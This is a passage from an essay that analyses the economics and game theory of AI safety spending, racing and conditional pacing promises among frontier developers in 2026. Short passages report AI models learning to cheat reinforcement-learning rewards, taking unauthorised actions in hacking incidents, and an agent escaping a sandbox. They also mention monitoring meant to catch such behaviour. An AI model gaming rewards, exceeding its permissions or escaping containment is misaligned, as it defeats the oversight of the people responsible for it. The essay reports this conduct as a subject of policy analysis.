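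A might well fail to do even the smaller amount. Winning customers from C could reduce C's revenue and slow it down, but facing another strong competitor could also make C hurry. In most of the racing models described earlier, adding a company makes the others less careful or creates danger of its own. A would need specific evidence that it had reduced C's dangerous work, for example that C had failed to raise money for a large training run because of A. C could also make the same argument, just as conveniently, about a company even worse than itself.

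There is also a moral objection, since we don't normally let people endanger one group of strangers because they have protected another. The objection is weaker for a global catastrophe, because the same people bear the risk from A and from C, so lowering the joint risk makes all of them safer. It is stronger for smaller disasters. If one of A's models shuts down a hospital, A can't justify that to the patients by saying that C would have shut down two hospitals somewhere else.

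If A has good evidence of displacement, it has a reason to stay in business, and perhaps to refuse an extra payment that would make it lose the lead. But that evidence is no reason to spend less on the safety of its own models when a cheap precaution would make them safer without slowing A down.

### Limits on what a developer owes

Singer's principle sets a very high limit on how much people should give. The stronger version has them give until they would lose something of comparable moral importance, which could leave them nearly as badly off as those they help. The weaker version lets them stop when giving more would sacrifice anything morally significant. Neither version fits a company well, because a company can't suffer. Its losses matter because they affect people, such as employees who lose their jobs, savers whose pensions hold its shares and customers who lose a useful product.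 Even so, the harm from a bankruptcy would be small compared with a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The demands on A and B are limited mostly because extra money stops being useful.

On the earlier figures, the fourth $4 billion of safety spending prevents only $3 billion of harm. A and B therefore have no duty to take the industry's total beyond $12 billion, however badly C behaves, unless C's behaviour makes further work more valuable. They also have no duty to take measures that can't work without C. Schwenkenbecher imagines three people trying to move a wardrobe that takes four to lift. If someone is trapped underneath, the three must try to help in some other way, but they have no duty to keep lifting when it can't work. Some agreements between developers may likewise work only if C joins in, in which case A and B should spend the money on something else.

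Singer also allows people to hold back if wearing themselves out now would make them less effective later. A developer could similarly argue that it must protect its revenue, because a company that falls behind can't pay for much safety research. The strength of this argument depends on how much revenue the developer would lose. Suppose A, which earns $60 billion a year and spends 4 per cent of it on safety, spends an extra $2.4 billion on safety this year and permanently loses a tenth of its revenue by doing so. If it keeps spending 4 per cent, its safety budget falls by $0.24 billion a year, and it takes ten years for these cuts to cancel out the extra spending. If the most dangerous period will come within a few years, A should spend the extra money now.

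Besides money, A could lose access to the very capable models its safety researchers need to study, and governments may listen less to a company that has dropped out of the lead. These are good reasons to avoid spending that would cripple the company, but they are easy to abuse, because a company can always say it will do more once it is bigger. The argument is more credible if the company says in advance how much it will spend later and when.

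Duties to shareholders limit safety spending less than executives sometimes suggest. Investors put in their money on certain terms, and managers are morally bound to respect them. But investors can't acquire a right to have the company put strangers in serious danger, because the strangers never agreed to it. B could therefore cite its shareholders as a reason to give less to shared research that mostly helps its rivals, but not as a reason to leave its own models unsafe.

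American company law gives boards wide discretion. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest. Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a large safety budget as protection against lawsuits, new regulation or a damaged reputation, all of which affect the long-term value of the shares. They face legal trouble mainly when they admit to ignoring that value. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors of Craigslist could not use a takeover defence to protect a public-service mission at the expense of the shares' financial value. Directors who paid C's share and announced that it would never benefit their shareholders would take a similar legal risk.

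Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's main business, don't need a financial reason to spend more than the company's fair share on safety. Delaware law requires them to consider shareholders' returns, the public purpose and the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they generally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. The board of Anthropic or OpenAI could almost certainly choose to cover part of a rival's share, or refuse to, without breaking the law.

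## What one developer's extra effort changes

When one developer spends more on safety, its rivals may respond by spending less. Economists call this crowding out, and in the simplest model of public goods it can completely offset the extra spending.

In the earlier example, each unit of safety cost 1, and three developers each valued the total, S, at 10 ln S. When each decided independently, they stopped at S = 10. Suppose they split the 10 units equally, at about 3.3 each, and developer A then commits to spending 6. B and C still want no more than 10 in total, so they cut back to 2 each. A has paid about 2.7 more without making anyone safer, and B and C have each saved about 1.3.

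Only a commitment above 10 raises the total. If A commits 12, B and C spend nothing and the total is 12. A then spends 8.7 units more than it did at first, but more than three-quarters of that only replaces what B and C used to spend. The two additional units of safety are worth about 1.8 to A, so a developer that counted only its own benefit would not make this commitment. But people outside the companies, who value the total at 270 ln S, gain about 49, so the commitment is well worth its cost for society as a whole.

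### Why rivals may cut back less

B and C can respond like this only if they know what A spends, and developers publish very little about their safety budgets. Some developers also have almost no safety spending to cut. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example, so xAI could cut very little if Anthropic spent more.

Rivals also gain a reputation from their own spending that A's spending can't give them. Suppose customers and recruits reward each developer with a further 2 ln *s* for its own spending, *s*. Acting alone, each developer then spends about 5.3, for a total of 16. If A commits to 12, B and C cut back to 4 each and the total rises to 20. A's extra 6.7 units therefore raise the total by 4, which is 60 per cent of A's increase.

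Crowding out is also weaker when rivals can't use what A buys. If A publishes a safety method, B may skip some of its own research. But A's filters and security protect only A's models, so rivals have as much reason as before to pay for their own, and perhaps slightly more. In the earlier example of three developers with risks of 2, 2 and 10 per cent, halving A's risk makes each percentage point that C cuts from its own risk about 1 per cent more valuable, because A is then less likely to cause a catastrophe that C's precautions couldn't prevent.

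Safety doesn't always depend on the sum of developers' efforts. In the search for a technical breakthrough, only the best effort counts, so rivals may stop work once A is clearly ahead, though little is lost if A succeeds and shares the result. Where safety depends on the weakest effort, nobody can free-ride on A, but A's extra effort achieves nothing by itself. Crowding out should therefore be most common in shared research, which is unfortunate because published methods are one of the few ways to make a careless rival safer.

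### One company slowing down in Gan's model

Rivals can also respond to a careful developer by changing their speed. Gan tests this in the takeoff model by limiting one of the three companies to a low share of compute for capability research and letting the other two choose the share that is best for them. When all three race, each puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

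| Slower company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three adopt the slower share | Slower company's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the best common pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

The first four columns come from Gan, and the last follows from Gan's formulas. In each case, one company's restraint achieves 27 to 30 per cent of the reduction that would result if all three were held to the same restraint. The slower company's chance of winning the prize also falls well below the one-third chance it had when everyone raced.

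Most of the benefit comes from the slower company's own models. If it adopted the best common pace and its rivals carried on at 50 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. The rivals also slow down, but this lowers the risk by only another four points. With one competitor now unlikely to win, each rival's chance of the prize rises from one in three to about one in two, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. Another month's head start also improves their prospects slightly less, by about 2.3 per cent instead of 2.5.

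Gan shows that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that each company keeps whether it wins or not, where *N* is the number of companies. With three companies, the threshold is 3, which is the size of the prize in the baseline, so a slight slowdown there has no effect on the rivals. With five companies, the threshold is 15, and the rivals speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

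Gan also assumes that each company creates a third of the danger when all of them move at the same pace. A company with better safeguards than its rivals probably creates less than a third, so it would remove less risk by slowing down. But the rivals in this model never copy a safety practice or lose staff to a company with a better reputation, and Anthropic's strategy depends on both happening.

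### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could make the whole industry safer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match them. Detailed public risk analyses help society oversee the industry. Amodei says the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

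The most specific part of the argument concerns recruitment. When candidates accept a job because Anthropic is known for some good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In terms of the earlier example, A's spending increases what B and C gain from their own spending, because they lose recruits if they fall behind. If this effect is strong enough, A's extra effort leads B and C to spend more.

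Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company does more to raise other developers' safety standards but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws others into both. If he is right that the industry's best safety practices are still far from adequate, the safety gains don't justify the acceleration. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

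### Whether rivals have copied Anthropic

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only pressure on them. California's SB 53 later made the practice a legal duty, including for companies that might never have copied it. Frameworks can also get weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic softened its own language about pausing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

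A more recent example is Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Amodei notes that the White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry. But a company can satisfy the Accord with an independent auditor who has far less access than an employee.

Talk spreads fastest among developers, but agreeing that everyone should slow down costs a company nothing until somebody does. On the day Amodei published the first essay on pacing, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down, as Parekh (2026) described in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

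The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Amodei doesn't name the practices he says other companies adopted, so outsiders can't check the claim, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, companies do seem to face pressure from staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed if the company hadn't paused some of its work (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

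There is also evidence that Anthropic is speeding up the race. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how fast a frontier developer is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

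The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's overall range was about 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

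METR studied one company and didn't ask whether its speed made others hurry, so its finding doesn't refute the Race to the Top. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster, which suggests it takes that danger seriously. It also gave METR access, a kind of openness rivals could copy. But the finding makes the tension Amodei describes much harder to dismiss. A company that doubles its pace gives its rivals a strong reason to speed up, and Anthropic's presence makes the world safer only if the safety practices they copy outweigh the harm from that extra speed.

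The practices that have spread so far are mostly visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing a framework or hiring an evaluator. Holding back capability research is expensive, and a company that does so can lose customers faster than it gains recruits. David Karpf is more pessimistic about the whole approach. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and observes that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

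### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies held back some work that summer. In early August OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own framework. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced it was also pausing some of its training.

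OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Models sometimes learn to cheat to get the reward, and both companies cited this training as one source of their models' unauthorised actions. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

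Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July, and had suspended outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Nolan noted that these transfers had begun in April, so they weren't purely a response to those incidents.

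The timing suggests a common cause rather than one company copying the other. Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents in July and had probably begun before OpenAI announced anything. OpenAI's example may have had more influence on Anthropic's decision to publish the details. Nolan thought the two companies appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

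Employees may have influenced both companies. In July, staff at several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed. It asks the American government to support an international effort to find ways to slow AI development across the industry, and says each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that the aim should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits on its pace instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

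These pauses show that a developer can stop some risky work for a few weeks without an agreement or a law. They provide much less evidence about whether it could stop for long, because both companies kept doing other research and each knew that its main rival was also distracted by security problems.

### How much a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

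The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of both measures with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. It compared when AI reaches a given level of ability with and without each measure, and took the median over a wide range of assumptions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), by two other researchers, uses the group's takeoff model to study waiting periods.

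| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay achieves little because staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas with existing models, and the delayed run can then use what they learn. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model, and each delay slows work on the next one. Even so, Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait gains only about four months, since researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

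These estimates all come from one group's model, so they don't confirm one another. They also measure only time. In Gan's model, three more days of safety research at the usual rate would reduce the later hazard by less than 1 per cent. Anthropic could gain more than that if it used the six weeks to fix weaknesses that would otherwise carry over into the next model, but a measure of days wouldn't capture this. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by the 14 days. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likened Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

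### Does a lone pause hand the lead to less careful developers?

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change which company was in front without creating the wider deliberation the world needs. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore expects it would slow down or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

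The argument holds only if a careless rival becomes more dangerous because the careful company has stopped. In the earlier three-developer example, a pause by careful developer A makes the world less safe only if it raises C's risk from 10 per cent to more than 11.8 per cent. That could happen if A's customers and researchers moved to C, or if governments started taking advice from C instead of A. But it might not, because in Gan's baseline, when a company slows down a lot, its rivals slow down too.

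If a six-week delay to pretraining sets a company back by only two or three days, the company can't lose much of its lead. The argument is therefore a weak reason to refuse short or partial pauses like those of 2026, but a much stronger reason not to stop all capability research for a year. It has also become stronger as AI speeds up research. If METR's estimate is right, a company that stops for a month now gives up about twice as much progress as it would have in 2025.

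The case for a careful developer keeping the lead depends on a particular view of how hard it is to align a very capable AI system. Some critics of Anthropic's position doubt that it matters who leads. They argue that if alignment is easy, any leader will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own system, and that if it is extremely hard, a careful leader will fail too. In the cases in between, though, a few more months of testing or a better safety team might decide the outcome. The critics' argument also doesn't cover misuse, because a company can keep full control of its model and still let customers do terrible things with it.

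Others think that if a leading developer stopped work, explained why and let outsiders verify the pause, it would put heavy pressure on its rivals and might persuade governments to act. Sceptics answer that a company can send this signal only once and would probably lose its influence if nobody followed. There is little evidence either way, because no frontier developer has tried a full pause. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" for people to stay in charge, and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

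A lead gives a careful company time to work on safety without falling behind its rivals. But that time makes people safer only if the company is willing to let its lead shrink when its models become dangerous. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, any developer that used its whole lead for safety would still need others to slow down.

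## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer that is afraid of falling behind can promise to be careful as long as its rivals are too. This is less risky for the developer than an unconditional promise, and it gives rivals a new reason to be careful. But it works only if each company can see what the others are doing.

Promises about safety come in three forms. A fixed promise, such as one not to train a stronger model until security improves, holds whatever rivals do. A matching promise commits a developer to a precaution for as long as its rivals take it too. A threshold promise takes effect only once enough others have joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, came into force only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, had joined.

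### When matching makes safety the best choice

Suppose developers A and B each decide every month whether to be careful or careless. The table gives their monthly payoffs in invented numbers, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is careless | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without any promises, each company does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by being careful. A fixed promise from A doesn't solve this, because B would then get 4 by being careless and only 3 by being careful. A would get nothing, although people outside the two companies would probably still be safer than if both were careless.

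Now suppose B promises to match A, and A believes it. A gets 3 a month if it is careful. If A is careless, B soon becomes careless too and A gets 1, so being careful is A's best choice. If A makes the same promise, being careful is B's best choice as well, even though neither company cares more about safety than before.

Whether A gains from being secretly careless depends largely on how soon B finds out. Over two years, a careful A earns 72. If A is careless from the start and B discovers this after *k* months, A earns 4*k* + (24 − *k*), which is more than 72 if the secret lasts more than 16 months. If the secret months also give A a lasting lead, worth an extra 1 a month after B finds out, A gains if the secret lasts more than 12 months.

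Matching also fails when the companies think carelessness isn't very dangerous. If each expects 3.5 a month when both are careless, B's threat to stop being careful gives A no reason to change. Matching can also fail if a third developer, C, has promised nothing. If C takes so many customers from A and B that each gets less than 1 when both are careful, they will both stop being careful.

A threshold promise protects A and B from that outcome, since they don't have to act until enough companies have joined. But the threshold is hard to choose. In the earlier three-developer example, C creates most of the risk. If members must halve their own risk once two of the three companies have joined, C can stay out, and the joint risk then falls only from 13.6 to 11.8 per cent. Requiring all three to join would cut the joint risk to 6.9 per cent, but C could then block the agreement by refusing.

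### Fudenberg and Koh's model

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

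A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap widens, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this danger until safety catches up, because the model that crossed the threshold still exists.

Until then, firm *i* earns *e*^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

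In the outcome Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader may pause at once, race a little further and then pause, or never pause, depending on the size of its lead and its distance above the threshold. It pauses only if safety is close enough behind, because during a long wait it would give up growth and still be exposed to disaster for most of that time. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed *g* and run no further risk.

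Whether this outcome is stable depends on the hazard. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, values from one of their examples. The "effective hazard" is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | General condition | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Less than (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
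| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | More than (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that both firms get from racing instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, both would rather race, so no threat can deter them. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is above that limit, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival never stops racing.

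A promise is therefore most useful at intermediate levels of hazard. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would each be 16 per cent better off if both paced than if both raced. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets about 1.5 per cent less if it slows down until the rival catches up than if it races from the start. Both firms would like to pace together, but neither wants to go first. If the hazard never rises too high, they can sustain pacing with a matching promise in which each keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach.

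Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from ½ to ¾ under a constant hazard, both limits fall by half, so firms can sustain pacing at lower levels of danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies respond to better safety research by racing harder. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a threshold to wait for, while Gan's fix their research share at the start.

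Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model internally and releasing it, and assume that a rival can see only the released model. A firm that breaks the agreement then builds up a lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag under their formula is about 0.61 of the model's time units. At a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, or roughly one-seventh as long. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the hazard is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

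They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the lag. METR's review of Anthropic is a possible model. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. To keep a matching promise, a rival only needs to know whether Anthropic is speeding up, not how. Anthropic also says it would expect its published figures, including its compute split, to shift if developers coordinated on pace, which would give rivals something to check.

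The model leaves out several things that matter to real developers. It has only two firms, and both know where the safety threshold is, which nobody knows for AI. The firms also care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of society's losses into account.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has moved from a fixed promise towards a conditional one. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

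Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

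| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the main threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably requires much stronger security |
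| AI automates AI research or greatly speeds it up | Log and analyse all critical development work, test models' alignment and pursue ambitious security projects | Show that neither leading states nor malicious staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

The last row may soon apply. It applies if, for example, progress doubles for reasons that plausibly involve automated research and further acceleration is likely. METR's finding about Anthropic's recent acceleration nearly fits this description.

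Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". It has made a separate set of promises that it says are meant to keep it in line with the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Holden Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's new version. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon need to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to do that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

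The old promise also put pressure on the people who assessed the risk. If they concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company would have had to stop, so they had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements but says he felt the pressure himself. This is a serious problem for any promise with a drastic penalty, including a matching promise. A developer that wanted to speed up would have a similar reason to conclude that its rivals weren't keeping their side.

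Karnofsky's other main argument is that evidence of danger arrives slowly. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons.

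Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The commenter had also warned that the security goals were unachievable, and says staff dismissed the warning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and mentioned rivals as a possible reason for them, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

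The critics' complaint matters for conditional promises too. B's matching promise influences A only if A expects B to keep it, and a company that drops a costly promise as the time to keep it approaches makes its next promise less credible. But a conditional promise requires less of the company, so the company may have less reason to break it.

Karnofsky himself expects little from the promises about competitors. He writes that they signal intentions but do not solve a coordination problem, partly because Anthropic can't easily learn what safeguards its rivals use or what their unreleased models can do. He also denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in the table above, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. But B has such an opportunity in the table too, since it gets 4 by being careless while A is careful. Matching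 would fail for this reason only if those companies would also refuse to slow down when everyone else did.

He doubted that a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down much on its own. OpenAI's decision in August to hold back Astra under its own framework is at least a partial counterexample, though the delay was short. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model doesn't depend on rivals either. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

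### Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards

Some policies let a developer do less when a rival does less. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's framework permits adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

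Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that Google's adoption of its measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had no such clause, but its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A capability that rivals had already released could therefore count for less, which has a similar effect. Anthropic's earlier policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to act.

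These clauses make much more sense for misuse than for accidents and loss of control. If C's model already gives a recipe for a weapon to anyone who asks, a filter on A's model protects few people. But a disaster at C doesn't prevent another at A. In the three-developer example, if A relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the joint risk rises from 13.6 to 16.2 per cent, even though C was already the most dangerous. OpenAI's test of whether the overall risk would increase is therefore sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge the result.

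The clauses could also trigger one another. If developer C releases a dangerous model, A might lower its safeguards to just above C's, and B might then treat A's new level as normal. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows such a decline but does not stop it.

### OpenAI's common limits and Kaplan's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that the limits rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

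OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal resembles a threshold promise whose threshold hasn't been set. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers aren't left behind, and says its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost".

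Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, so it misses what the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the other two: a company can change its score by adjusting its training or the test format, and a cap on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

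The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The last column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same problem, with almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

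The two companies' losses are also not directly comparable, because each measures its models on its own code. A common limit would need a shared test that developers could not train on. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but companies would have more to argue about if one seemed to have crossed a limit. An outside audit of compute could help by revealing a shift towards reinforcement learning that the loss does not show.

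### Voluntary standards in the chemical industry

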